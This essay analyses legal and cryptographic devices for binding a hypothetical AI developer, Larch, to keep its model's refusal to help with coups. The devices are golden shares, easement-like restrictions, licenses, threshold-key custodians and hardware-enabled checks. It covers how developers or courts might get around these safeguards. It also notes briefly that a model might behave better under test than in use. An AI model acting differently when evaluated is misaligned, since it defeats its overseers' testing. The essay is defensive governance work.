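### British and European golden shares

Britain used golden shares, usually called special shares there, widely when it privatized state companies in the 1980s. The government kept a single £1 share with a veto over matters such as a foreign takeover or the sale of important assets, and it still holds one in Rolls-Royce and one in the arms maker BAE Systems. The government did not always use its veto. In 1989 it gave up its share in Jaguar more than a year early, which cleared the way for Ford to buy the carmaker.

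The European Court of Justice struck down several of these arrangements in the 2000s, including Portuguese, French, Spanish and Dutch ones. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's special share in BAA, the airport operator, which let the government block the sale of certain airports and came with a 15% limit on any one investor's voting shares. EU rules on the free movement of capital forbid member states to restrict investment from other member states without a strong public reason, and the court held that such powers discourage investors. Britain argued that any private company could put the same terms in its articles, but the court rejected this argument because the state had arranged these terms.

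That reasoning may not apply to a share that founders voluntarily give to a private charity, because the treaty rule on capital is addressed mainly to states. The question isn't fully settled, since the court has applied other free-movement rules to powerful private bodies such as football associations and trade unions. The issue would matter only for a company in the EU, not for a Delaware charter.

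Belgium won its case in 2002 because its government could oppose only specified decisions about strategic gas assets, had to act by a strict deadline and on objective grounds, and was subject to court review. Larch's drafters could learn from these limits.

### A clause for Larch

Suppose the holder is a private research institute. The terms of its golden share might read as follows.

> 1. Without the Holder's written consent, Larch will not let anyone use, or give anyone a copy of, a Covered Model that has failed the Coup Test or has not taken it.
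> 2. A Covered Model is any model above the capability level in Schedule A that Larch, or a company it controls, trains or runs. Every altered version counts as a new model.
> 3. The Coup Test consists of 1,000 requests for help with seizing or keeping power illegally. The Tester named in Schedule B writes the requests, keeps them secret from Larch and puts them to the version of the model that users will have. A model fails if it gives substantial help with more than ten requests. The first result counts.
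> 4. Listed staff may use a model that has failed, or has not taken the test, for training and safety research on isolated machines. The Holder may inspect the list and the records of use.
> 5. The Holder must answer a request for consent within ten business days. If it does not, the Deputy named in Schedule B decides. Failure to answer never counts as consent.
> 6. Larch may withdraw a model, or make it refuse more requests, at any time.
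> 7. Nobody may change these terms or schedules, or the standard for passing the test, without the Holder's consent and the votes of 80% of the other shares.

This draft restricts the use of a model that does not refuse, whatever the reason, without using the word "removing". Retraining the present model produces an altered version, which has to take the test, as does a successor that never had the refusal. A private copy for the chief executive breaks clause 1, unless the chief executive is on the list in clause 4 and is really doing research. The Tester examines the model as users will have it, so Larch could not get around the test by leaving the model unchanged and switching off a filter around it.

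The Tester, a separate party from Larch and the Holder, decides whether a model has failed, which avoids the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Delaware law allows this because section 102(d) lets a charter provision depend on facts outside the charter, including another person's decision, if the charter explains clearly how those facts take effect. US Steel's pricing rule similarly depends on an index that someone else publishes.

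A numerical test will sometimes fail a model that should pass, or pass one that should fail. If the requests are a random sample, a model that would help with 7 in 1,000 of all such requests would fail about 10% of the time, and one that would help with 15 in 1,000 would pass about 12% of the time. The first result counts because Larch could otherwise repeat the test until a bad model passed. Using more requests would reduce both errors but would cost more and use up secret questions faster. A model might also behave better under test than in real use, and the drafting can't do much about that.

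Larch can make most repairs without asking for consent. If the model has been refusing to help historians who study coups, Larch can retrain it and release the new version, provided that it still passes the test. Larch needs consent only when it thinks the test itself is wrong, perhaps because the Tester has counted a history lesson as help with a coup. Exempting all "improvements" would probably be too broad. US Steel's charter has a similar exemption for sourcing changes intended to benefit the company or its customers, and a company's lawyers could describe almost any change that way.

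Clause 6 covers the common kind of emergency, in which a model is doing harm and Larch has to restrict it at once. A harder case is one in which an agency trying to stop a coup urgently needs help that the model refuses to give. It would be better for the Holder to keep somebody on call who can consent within hours to loosening the refusal than for the founders to let Larch loosen it for 72 hours and explain afterward. Many coups are over in less than 72 hours, so that exception would be most useful to the people the clause is meant to stop. Keeping somebody on call is expensive, though, and occasionally the answer will come too late.

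### Whether a veto over software can work

One objection is that software changes too often for a veto to work. A steel plant closes once, and the whole town knows, but a developer may alter its models, filters and instructions many times a week. No outside institute could review each change or reliably tell which ones weaken a safeguard. If it tried, Larch would fall behind its competitors, and the Holder would probably start approving everything.

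The best answer is to apply the veto to a measured result instead of to the changes themselves. Larch's engineers can then change whatever they like, and the Holder is involved only if a model fails the test or Larch wants to change the test. The test can be largely automatic. For small updates, the founders could relax clause 2 so that Larch releases first and the Tester checks within a day, with Larch bound to restore the earlier version if the new one fails. This would remove most of the delay, but a bad version could be in use for a day.

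This works only for safeguards that somebody can test from outside. A refusal can be tested this way because a tester can make the request and see how the model responds. Checking a promise to monitor for misuse, or to limit which employees can access the weights, would require inspectors, and the Holder would have to rely more on what Larch chose to show them. Even for the refusal, the Tester can examine only the models it knows about. Larch could break clause 1 by training a copy in secret, and the Holder might learn of it only from an employee. A court could declare the board's approval of such a copy void, but that would not recover a copy somebody had already taken.

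## Restricting the asset, as conservation easements restrict land

Under the terms of its golden share, Larch could still sell a model that had passed the Coup Test. The buyer could then retrain the model to help with coups, because the share binds only Larch. A trust that chooses Larch's directors has the same gap, because it also controls only the company and would not bind a buyer of the model.

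Landowners dealt with a similar problem by restricting the land itself. If a farmer signs a contract with a charity promising never to build on a meadow, the contract ordinarily doesn't bind someone who later buys the farm. If the farmer instead gives the charity a conservation easement, the farmer gives up the right to build there and so cannot sell that right to anyone. Later owners presumably pay less for the meadow because they can't build on it, and the charity doesn't have to vet them or trust their motives.

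### How a conservation easement works

1. The owner signs a deed that lists what nobody may do on the land, such as dividing it or building outside a marked area, and what the owner may still do, such as farming. In a survey by the Land Trust Alliance (2014), an association of charities that protect land, owners had donated about two-thirds of the easements outright.
2. The parties record the deed in the county land records, where anyone who checks the title before buying should find it.
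3. A charity (usually called a land trust) or a public agency holds the easement. It can stop the forbidden uses but does not own the land. If the owner claimed a federal tax deduction, the holder may pass the easement only to another qualifying body that will pursue the same purposes, under a Treasury regulation reproduced by Tax Notes.
4. The holder inspects the land, typically at least once a year.
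5. If the owner breaks the terms, the holder asks for a repair and, if that fails, sues. In some states the attorney general can sue too.
6. If the owner claimed the deduction, only a court can end the easement, and only after finding that its purpose has become impossible or impractical to achieve.

The US Tax Court has enforced the last condition strictly. In *Carpenter v. Commissioner* (2012), it refused a deduction because the deed also let the owner and the holder end the easement by written agreement (Melchiorre 2020, *Select Charitable Contribution Cases*). The public pays for this permanence through the deduction, which cost between $1.6 billion and $2.9 billion in 2016, according to a former Treasury official's estimate cited in *Enforcing Conservation Easements* (McLaughlin 2022). An AI developer that gave up the right to remove a safeguard would get no such deduction.

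### Why easements needed statutes

Most conservation easements would have been of doubtful validity under the common law, which judges developed case by case. As McLaughlin explains, judges worried that restrictions on land would stop people from developing or selling it. They particularly disliked restrictions held "in gross", meaning by someone with no neighboring land that benefited, because a later owner who wanted a release might not be able to find the holder. They also recognized only four kinds of easement that merely stopped an owner from doing something, which protected the flow of air, the flow of light, the flow of water in artificial streams, and the physical support of land or buildings. If a charity with no land nearby had a right to keep a meadow empty, that right would have been held in gross and would not have been one of the four kinds.

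State legislatures removed these obstacles. Just over half the states have adopted some form of the Uniform Conservation Easement Act, a model law from 1981, and the others have their own statutes. In return, lawmakers required the easements to serve conservation or another approved public purpose, and generally allowed only charities and public bodies to hold them.

The legislatures made an exception for purposes they approved of, which do not include AI safety, and left the general rules mostly alone. Larch could not get around those rules by putting a conservation easement on its data center, and even if that worked, Larch could run the model somewhere else.

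### How well easements have lasted

McLaughlin counts more than 40 million acres under easement. Few easements have ended. The 409 land trusts that completed the 2014 survey held 27,538 easements and had released 35 entirely and 155 in part, less than 0.7% in total. About half of the releases since 2006 resulted from condemnation, in which a government takes land for public use, or from settlements to avoid it.

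Amendments were more common. There were 2,093, equal to 7.6% of the number of easements, and most were harmless or helpful. Of the 1,262 amendments since 2006 that the land trusts classified by main purpose, 319 corrected errors, 268 added land and ten reduced restrictions. The land trusts were reporting on themselves, though, and many easements were still young. Easement use grew quickly only from about 1990, so many easements have not yet bound an owner who did not choose them.

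Those later owners are often involved in disputes over easements. Rissman and Butsic (2010), in *Land trust defense and enforcement of conserved areas*, surveyed 205 land trusts and found that 47% had faced at least one violation or legal challenge. Disputes that cost more than $5,000, not counting staff time, were rarer, at about one for every 279 easements. Of 25 such disputes over easements, 16 involved an owner who had not been a party to the original deed.

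Challenges have become more frequent since then. Terrafirma, an insurer that more than 560 land trusts have joined, received 1.9 claims per thousand insured parcels in 2013 and 16.7 in 2024, according to the Land Trust Alliance's *2025 Trends Briefing* (2025). Some of that increase may reflect better reporting, since claims costing more than $5,000 rose more slowly, from 0.5 per thousand in 2013 to 1.4 in 2022. In one case, an owner argued unsuccessfully that a 2,500-seat amphitheater was agricultural because each performance would mention agriculture for 30 seconds.

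Land trusts pay for these disputes from reserves, endowments and insurance. Terrafirma spent over $9.2 million on more than 350 challenges between 2013 and October 2025, and lost only about 1% of its cases. That rate excludes violations that nobody pursued. Among the land trusts in Rissman and Butsic's survey that had faced a violation or challenge, 27% would have considered legal action at least once if they had had more money. A staff member told the researchers that "often non-enforcement is the answer you come up with."

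Terrafirma covers up to $500,000 per claim. The Land Trust Alliance knows of about 17 cases that cost more than that, including at least one that cost over $3 million. A holder fighting a leading AI developer would face a much richer opponent than any of these landowners, and the disputed facts would be harder to observe than a building on protected land. Annual inspections, which may be enough to catch an illegal house, would be far too slow for a model that somebody could copy between inspections.

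### Two easements that failed

In 2001 the owner of a 400-acre farm in Virginia gave an easement to Wetlands America Trust, a conservation charity. The deed banned new buildings except "farm buildings", which it did not define. White Cloud Nine Ventures bought half the farm in 2008 and put up a building for a creamery, a bakery and wine storage, with a tasting room open to the public. The charity sued, alleging 14 violations.

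In *Wetlands America Trust, Inc. v. White Cloud Nine Ventures, L.P.*, the trust lost its attempt to enforce a conservation easement. Writing for Virginia's Supreme Court, McClanahan (2016) held that the disputed terms were ambiguous and that courts must read ambiguous restrictions in favor of the free use of land. The state's conservation easement statute had made these easements valid but, in the court's view, had not changed the old rule for interpreting them. The legislature later overruled the decision by statute.

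Larch could not expect such help. A judge who applied the same rule to a phrase like "removing the refusal" might well read it in the buyer's favor, which is another reason to prefer a numerical test.

The Water Works Board of Birmingham, Alabama, agreed in a 2001 settlement to put a conservation easement on land it owned, and eventually created one with itself as the holder. Alabama's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the Board had not kept its promise, because an owner cannot hold an easement over its own land. McLaughlin thinks the ruling was wrong, partly because the state attorney general could have enforced the easement.

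She prefers the reasoning of a California court in a dispute over 417 acres in Malibu. John Paul DeJoria had conveyed both the land and an easement over it to the same land trust, which defaulted on a loan and lost the land to foreclosure. A later owner wanted to build there and argued that the easement had ended when the land trust acquired both, but the court held that it had survived.

Attorneys general have no comparable role in enforcing AI safeguards that a developer adopts voluntarily. So if Larch held the restriction on its own model, nobody else could enforce it, and the Alabama court's worry would be justified.

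### Why model weights are harder to restrict

No public register shows who owns a set of model weights or what restrictions apply to them, and no statute lets a charity hold an easement over them. Larch would have to rely on the general law of movable property, where American judges have been even less willing than in land law to let restrictions bind an object's later owners.

The leading recent case is *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), about printer cartridges. Lexmark sold some cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Impression Products acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them, and Lexmark sued for patent infringement. The US Supreme Court held that Lexmark had used up its patent rights in each cartridge by selling it, whatever the customer had agreed to. Lexmark could still sue its own customers for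 breach of contract, but it could not sue Impression Products for patent infringement over those cartridges.

If Larch sold a copy of its weights on the condition that nobody remove the refusal, it would probably be in a similar position. It could sue the first buyer for breaking the contract but might have no claim against the second. British judges have sometimes gone further. In 1926 the Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, stopped the buyer of a steamship from using it in ways that conflicted with an existing charter that the buyer knew about. But an English judge declined to follow that decision in 1958, and it would be weak authority for a Delaware company trying to protect its safeguards.

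In *The New Servitudes* (2008), the law professor Molly Van Houweling compared restrictions like these with older ones on land. A servitude is a restriction or right that stays with property when its owner changes. She examined whether the traditional objections to servitudes also apply to restrictions on goods and software. Those objections are that buyers may not learn of a restriction or may need a lot of time or money to investigate it, that it may outlive its usefulness, and that it may harm people who had no part in the bargain.

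The worry about notice seems weak for a frontier model, because few companies could buy one and their lawyers would read the terms closely. Harm to outsiders is also a poor reason to reject Larch's restriction, which exists to protect them. Time is a more serious problem. A model may be obsolete in a year or two, whereas a meadow can remain worth protecting for a century, and a test written for one model may make little sense for its successors.

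Copyright might give Larch more control than a notice attached to the file. The buyer of a lawful copy may resell it, but generally may not make more copies or adapt the work. Retraining a model to remove the refusal arguably adapts it.

However, it is unclear whether weights qualify for copyright. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture made by an AI system. Engineers choose a model's design and training data, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Larch could reply that copyright covers the machine-readable code that a compiler automatically produces from a programmer's code. But the compiler translates something a person wrote, and nobody writes the weights in a comparable sense. Larch might have a stronger claim under British law, because a 1988 statute gives copyright in some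 computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them.

### Twitter's promise about its patents

Patents are easier to restrict than weights. The US Patent and Trademark Office records who owns them, and a buyer generally has to respect licenses that earlier owners granted. Twitter tried to use this in the Innovator's Patent Agreement, which it announced in 2012 and put into effect in 2013.

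Engineers usually sign over the patents on their inventions to their employer, which can then use them to sue others or sell them to someone who will. In an agreement with its engineers, Twitter promised to use their patents only defensively unless the inventors gave permission, which it could not pay or threaten them to get. The agreement also said these promises would bind any later owner of the patents. The inventors therefore held the restriction and were its natural enforcers. Twitter first applied the agreement to a patent on Loren Brichter's invention of pulling down a list to refresh it.

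The restriction had a large exception. Twitter could count a lawsuit as defensive if the target had used its own patents offensively against anyone in the previous ten years, and a good part of the technology industry had done so.

A few startups adopted the agreement, but it did not become standard. When Twitter prepared to go public in 2013, it warned investors that the restrictions could limit its ability to sell or license its patents. Its lawyers therefore took seriously the possibility that a buyer would be bound. No court appears to have decided whether it would be. Elon Musk's takeover in 2022 did not test this, because he bought the whole company and the patents stayed with it.

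Larch could make a similar promise to the researchers who train its models. They would know more about the refusal than most outside trustees, and a buyer might not want to fight them in public. But many would own Larch stock, and requiring their permission would be a weak safeguard if they stood to gain from the sale.

### Letting an outside body own the model

Larch could go further and transfer its rights in the weights to the research institute that holds the golden share, and the institute would license them back. Larch could still run the model, sell access to it and retrain it, as long as every version in use passed the Coup Test. A company that bought Larch's business would get the license but not ownership of the model. If it used a version that failed the test, it would be using the institute's property without permission, and the institute could ask a court to stop it.

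This arrangement fits the *Lexmark* ruling better than a restricted sale does. The Supreme Court distinguished licenses from sales because a licensor keeps its rights in what it licenses and is not trying to control goods that belong to someone else.

Free software is a working example. Many programmers on the GNU project, which produces software that anyone may use and change, have assigned their copyrights to the Free Software Foundation, a charity. The foundation licenses the work back to them and promises to keep it free. In 2008 it sued Cisco over products that contained its software, and the two settled the following year. The foundation had two advantages that Larch's institute would lack. People had written the code, so it clearly qualified for copyright, and Cisco had sold the products openly, so outsiders could examine them.

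The wording of the license would matter a great deal, because American courts distinguish a condition, which limits what the licensee has permission to do, from an ordinary promise. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that somebody who breaks a condition of a software license can infringe the copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another held that players who broke a video game's ban on automated play had not infringed, because the ban had too little to do with copying or any other right that copyright protects. Larch's license should therefore give permission to copy and adapt the weights only for versions that pass the test. A separate promise to "maintain safeguards" would probably support only a claim for breach of contract.

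If copyright does not protect the weights, the institute would have to rely on the contract and on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It could use trade secret law against a buyer that knowingly took the weights in breach of the license. But that protection ends if the weights become public, and it does not apply to a competitor that develops a similar model independently.

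Investors would probably dislike this arrangement more than they would a golden share. Larch's most valuable asset would belong to somebody else, and lenders could not take it as ordinary security for a loan. The founders could reduce the risk by barring the institute from selling the weights, raising the price of the license, or ending the license except for a serious breach. Even then, a bankrupt party may be able to stop performing the license, because it is a contract. The institute and Larch could also agree to loosen it without the court approval that protects a tax-deducted easement.

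A larger problem is that a license for Larch's present weights would not restrict a successor that Larch trained from scratch, just as White Cloud's easement did not cover the 50 acres its owner already had next door. The founders could require Larch to transfer every future model as well. They should write that Larch "hereby assigns" its rights, because an agreement to assign them later would let somebody else acquire them first. Stanford University lost exclusive control of patents on an HIV test partly because its researcher had only agreed to assign his inventions to it later, and then signed a form that assigned them immediately to a company. But no wording would cover a model built by a new company that hired Larch's engineers and used none of its weights.

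## Placing cryptographic keys with outside custodians

A golden share or a license can forbid Larch from releasing a model that helps with coups, but Larch's engineers would still be able to release it. The Holder would have to discover the release and go to court while people were already using the model. Larch's founders could instead build a release system that requires a cryptographic key held by outsiders. A later board would then have to persuade those outsiders before any release, and if they refused, Larch, not the Holder, would have to sue.

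Placing keys with outside custodians changes who suffers from delay. It also eases the money problem that land trusts face, because a custodian spends almost nothing by refusing to use a key.

A cryptographic key is a long number that a computer needs for a particular operation, such as unscrambling a file or adding a digital signature that other computers can check. If one custodian held the whole key, Larch would depend on that custodian's honesty and good health. Giving copies to several custodians would guard against loss, but any one of them could release the model without the others.

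### How a threshold scheme works

A threshold scheme avoids this by splitting a key among n people so that any k of them can use it but fewer cannot. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir used a curve instead. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and more complicated curves need more points.

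Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it.

1. Larch picks a prime number larger than the secret, say 101, and does all the arithmetic on a clock with 101 hours, so that 107 becomes 6.
2. It picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses them with the secret to write a curve: q(x) = 42 + 3x + 2x².
3. It gives each custodian one point on the curve. The five shares are q(1) = 47, q(2) = 56, q(3) = 69, q(4) = 86 and q(5) = 6.
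4. Any three custodians can work out the curve and read off its value at zero, which is the secret. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 3 × 47 − 3 × 56 + 69 = 42.

If only custodians 1 and 2 cooperate, they can work out that the secret is the third share minus 27. Because the third share could equally well be any number from 0 to 100, the secret could also be any of those numbers, so they have learned nothing about it. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the method is the same.

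The custodians can also replace their shares without changing the key, by using a new curve with the same value at zero. A thief who stole one share before the replacement and another after it could not combine them to recover the key.

Shamir imagined executives putting their shares of the company's key into a machine that briefly rebuilt it to sign a check. That would be a poor design for Larch, because whoever ran the machine could keep the key and never need the custodians again. In newer schemes, such as the decryption scheme in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026), each party creates its own share, applies it separately and passes on only a partial result. A computer then combines the partial results without anyone ever having the complete key.

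### The internet's root-zone key

Volunteers have helped guard one of the internet's most important keys in a similar way since 2010. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that the address it receives is genuine, and these signatures form a chain that leads back to a single key for the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates this key as part of a set of functions called IANA.

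The DNS root zone's signing key stays inside devices that never connect to a network and can destroy it if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), switching on a device requires smartcards belonging to three of seven crypto officers, who must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN. According to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), the cards are in deposit boxes at the site, and each box takes two physical keys to open, one of which the officer takes home. Every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, so the PIN adds no real protection.

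The officers meet for a filmed ceremony four times a year, alternating between Virginia and California, according to slides by Ondřej Filip. Seven other volunteers each hold a share of a backup key. Any five of them can rebuild the key, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

These volunteers do not have a true veto. If the officers cannot attend and time is short, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets the operator drill open the deposit boxes on camera. If neither site is accessible, the operator can make a temporary key elsewhere. These fallbacks are sensible for the internet, where a missed signature could make domain names stop working worldwide. The officers' main role is to help the public trust the process. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government diagram from 2008, showed a stronger arrangement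 in which several organizations would each hold part of the root key, but the adopted design left one operator in charge.

If Larch copied the emergency procedure, its board could declare the custodians unavailable and drill open their safe deposit boxes. Giving each custodian a deputy with a sealed spare share would be safer. Larch's keys would also need replacing from time to time, as IANA's root keys do (IANA plans for each to last about five years). Larch would have to restrict the power to replace them, because a board that could do so alone could appoint friendlier custodians.

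### How often a 3-of-5 scheme would fail

Suppose each of five custodians independently has a 10% chance of giving way when Larch's board asks for an improper release. The chance that exactly three give way is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%. Adding the chances that four or five give way brings the total to about 0.86%, compared with 10% for a single custodian.

The same arithmetic applies to the opposite risk, that too few custodians are available when Larch has a proper request. If each custodian has a 10% chance of being unreachable, there is a 0.86% chance that at least three are unreachable and too few are left. Raising the threshold increases this risk and reduces the other, while lowering it does the reverse.

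| Custodians needed | Enough give way | Too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These are the chances for one request, so the overall risk grows with the number of requests. If Larch made 50 proper requests a year, there would be about a 35% chance of having too few custodians for at least one of them. An improper request that fails nine times may also succeed on the tenth attempt.

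The weakest assumption is that the custodians' risks are independent. Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of giving way, but half of that risk comes from a single court order that would bind all five. The chance that at least three give way rises to about 5.1%, six times the earlier figure. If all the risk came from that one order, five custodians would offer no more protection than one.

Requiring several keys to change the software of Oasis, an application for managing cryptocurrency, did not prevent a court-ordered change. In February 2022 a thief took about $325 million in cryptocurrency from Wormhole, a service for moving assets between blockchains, and later used Oasis to manage some of it. A year after the theft, England's High Court ordered Oasis to do whatever was necessary to retrieve the assets, and the company used the keys to comply, according to a statement in Blockworks'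 *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023). Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* explains that Oasis added an outsider to the group of key holders, and the outsider then changed the software and took the assets. There is no public judgment, according to *High Court orders ethical crypto hack* (2024), so the court's reasoning is unknown. But the case suggests that key holders who all answer to one company offer little protection against an order addressed to that company.

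### What the keys could guard

Larch's custodians could hold a signing key. Larch would set up its servers to run only models with a valid signature, and the custodians would sign a version only after the Tester certified that it had passed the Coup Test. They would sign a digital fingerprint of the whole package, including the weights, filters and standing instructions, so changing any part would invalidate the signature.

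Custodians could also hold a key that decrypts stored weights. This key may be most useful for protecting the non-refusing research copy that the golden share's terms allow. Larch could keep that copy encrypted so that each use required three custodians. But a developer could still train another model or keep a copy that the key does not protect.

Larch also controls its own servers, so it could remove the signature check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes moving such checks into the hardware. A separate processor would monitor each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could permanently disable the chip if somebody tampered with it. Changing the rules would require approval from a minimum number of named parties. The paper estimates that chips with the design built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development,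 although adding parts to existing chips would be quicker.

The companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers approvals that expire and a fallback set of baseline rules. If approvals expired, Larch's custodians could end a permission they regretted by not renewing it. But a model already in use would also stop working if the custodians were merely unreachable.

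Decryption has a similar weakness, because a computer ordinarily has to decrypt weights to run them. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that makes a copied model file useless without the key, but an authorized user's machine still decrypts the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes dividing a model among many participants so that none of them ever holds all of it. The pieces keep changing in ways that cancel out, so pieces collected at different times do not form a working model. The method has a commercial purpose, which is to stop participants from taking the model. Larch could use the same idea to make outsiders necessary, but they would have to run part of the model for every request, which is far more work than signing an occasional release.

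Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the most ambitious proposal. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt the weights, so any four could block it. The aim is to stop the United States, which would have 52% of the votes, from taking over the project. Forethought recommends this only "if technically feasible" and calls the note a work in progress.

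### Who owns the key, and whom the custodian serves

A key is information, so the rules about who owns a physical object may not settle who owns it. If the agreement treated the key as Larch's property, a later board or a bankruptcy trustee could ask for it back. Larch might also argue that the key was its trade secret. In the 2016 dispute described below, the Justice Department cited evidence that Apple regarded its signing key as one of its most confidential secrets.

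Each custodian should therefore create its own share on its own device. Under the agreement, the custodians would own these shares, which are used to approve the release of Larch's model, and Larch should have no right to see them or have them returned.

The custodians' legal role matters just as much. If they were Larch's agents, they would generally have to sign whenever the board lawfully told them to, and Larch could usually dismiss them. An escrow agent is a better model. It holds something under an agreement between two parties, here Larch and the Holder, and may release it only on the agreed conditions, so neither party can give it orders alone.

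The custodians could then owe Larch only four duties: to keep their shares safe, to prove every year that they still had them, to sign within a set time once the Tester had certified a model, and to refuse to sign a failed model unless the Holder had consented. Duties this narrow would spare custodians from making judgments about AI that they may not be qualified to make. These duties would also let a court order a custodian to sign a model that had clearly passed, which would protect Larch from a custodian who refused out of spite or demanded money. Three custodians could still be persuaded to break the rules.

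### Court orders and contempt

A government may also want the key. In June 2013 the FBI was investigating one user of Lavabit, an encrypted email service, and obtained a court order to collect information about that user's messages, though not their contents. The information was unreadable without Lavabit's private keys, which protected more than 400,000 users. Ladar Levison, who owned and ran Lavabit, objected that handing over the keys would expose all of those users.

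On August 1 a judge ordered Levison to produce the keys by the next afternoon. He supplied an 11-page printout in 4-point type, much of it illegible. On August 5 the judge held him and the company in contempt, with a penalty of $5,000 a day, and he handed over usable keys two days later. He also shut Lavabit down. *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), a federal appeals court decision, upheld the penalties but did not decide whether the government had been entitled to the keys, because Levison had not properly raised the point in the lower court.

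Levison was easy to pressure because he was the only person who had to give in, whereas a government would need three of Larch's custodians. But the court did not accept his objection as an excuse for disobeying, and a court would probably not accept a custodian's promise to Larch either. The case is also a reason to use a separate key for each model and purpose, so that a key surrendered under one order does not unlock everything else.

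Levison eventually lost, but he delayed the FBI for almost six weeks. A delay like that could be enough against somebody trying to seize power in a few days.

The Apple dispute was about whether Apple had to use its signing key, not whether it had to hand the key over. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a phone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. Apple would have to disable the feature that erased the phone after ten wrong passcodes, and might have to write new software to do so, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers.

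Apple asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the government wanted a power that Congress had withheld (filing quoted in Good Morning America, *Apple Files to Vacate Court Order in San Bernardino iPhone Case*, 2016). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2016) supported Apple and argued that the Act did not let the government make a company create and authenticate software.

In its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), the Justice Department relied on a 1977 Supreme Court test to argue that Apple should have to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Under that test, courts consider how closely the company is connected to the matter, whether the burden is unreasonable and whether its help is necessary. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. In a footnote, the department cited the Lavabit case and suggested that Apple could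 hand over its source code and signing key instead if it preferred less work. The FBI then got into the phone with someone else's help and dropped the request, so no appeals court ruled on it. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar order against Apple in February 2016.

A custodian would have a weaker argument about burden than Apple did, since applying a key share takes moments and requires no new software. It would have to challenge the order's purpose instead. The All Writs Act supports courts' existing powers, such as enforcing a search warrant, but does not let officials demand whatever signature they would find useful. An order to unlock stored evidence would therefore be easier to justify than one to release a model without its refusals, although Congress could pass a law that went further.

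### Liability for refusing and for agreeing

Custodians could be sued whichever way they decide. Suppose a new model would earn Larch $10 million a day and three custodians wrongly refuse to sign it for a month. Larch could claim $300 million from people it may pay a few thousand dollars a year. If the custodians wrongly sign, the Holder could sue them for breach of the agreement. People the model harmed might sue too, though American courts are often reluctant to hold someone liable for another person's deliberate crime. Custodians who knew the model had failed the test would have a weaker defense.

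Few sensible people would accept this risk without protection. The agreement could make custodians liable only for dishonesty or gross carelessness, and excuse them for obeying a court order if they had first warned the Holder and given it time to appeal, though a secrecy order might forbid the warning. The founders could also protect custodians more strongly when they refuse than when they agree, because Larch can recover from a late release but nobody can recall a model that others have copied. Investors would reasonably object that a custodian with nothing to lose by refusing might use the threat of refusal to extort the company.

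Larch should also indemnify the custodians, which means paying their legal costs and any damages they owe. But Larch would often be suing them, and a hostile board might stop paying, so the founders should put enough money to cover these costs into a separate fund at the start. Insurance could help, but policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and penalties, and an insurer might press a custodian to settle by signing. The government may pay the reasonable costs of obeying an order, as it offered to do for Apple, but that would not cover the costs of a lawsuit by Larch.

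### Custodians in several countries

Larch could make the custodians more independent by choosing them from different countries. An American court generally cannot force a Swiss organization with no American presence to use its share without help from the Swiss authorities. With a 3-of-5 scheme, Larch should have no more than two custodians in any one country. That country's courts could then compel at most two of the three approvals needed for a release, and could not stop the other three custodians from approving one.

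The custodians would have to be truly independent of one another. Five branches of one international trust company could be vulnerable, because a court with power over the parent might order it to use the keys held by all five. In 2023 an English court similarly ordered the cryptocurrency exchange Huobi to move frozen assets from offshore accounts into England, where a fraud victim could collect them, according to Debevoise's *Commercial Court Orders Crypto Exchange to Transfer Frozen Assets into Jurisdiction* (2023).

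A court might also order Larch to get the foreign custodians to cooperate, and punish Larch if they refused. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple accused of fraud said they could not bring money back from a trust in the Cook Islands, because its terms removed them as trustees once an American court became involved. A federal appeals court upheld a contempt finding against them, partly because they still had power over the trust. Larch would have a better defense if it had given up control of the custodians years before any dispute and kept no power to replace them.

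## Promising to pay if safeguards are removed

If Larch's founders lack the votes to put a golden share in the charter, or the months needed to recruit custodians in several countries, a contract is a quicker option. Larch could promise the research institute that it won't let anyone use a model that has failed the Coup Test, except for the permitted safety research, and that it will pay a large sum if it breaks that promise. The board can ordinarily approve such a contract in one meeting, without a stockholder vote or a filing with the state. The board could still remove the refusal if it were willing to pay, so the arrangement looks more like an ordinary commercial contract than Moelis's contract with its founder did.

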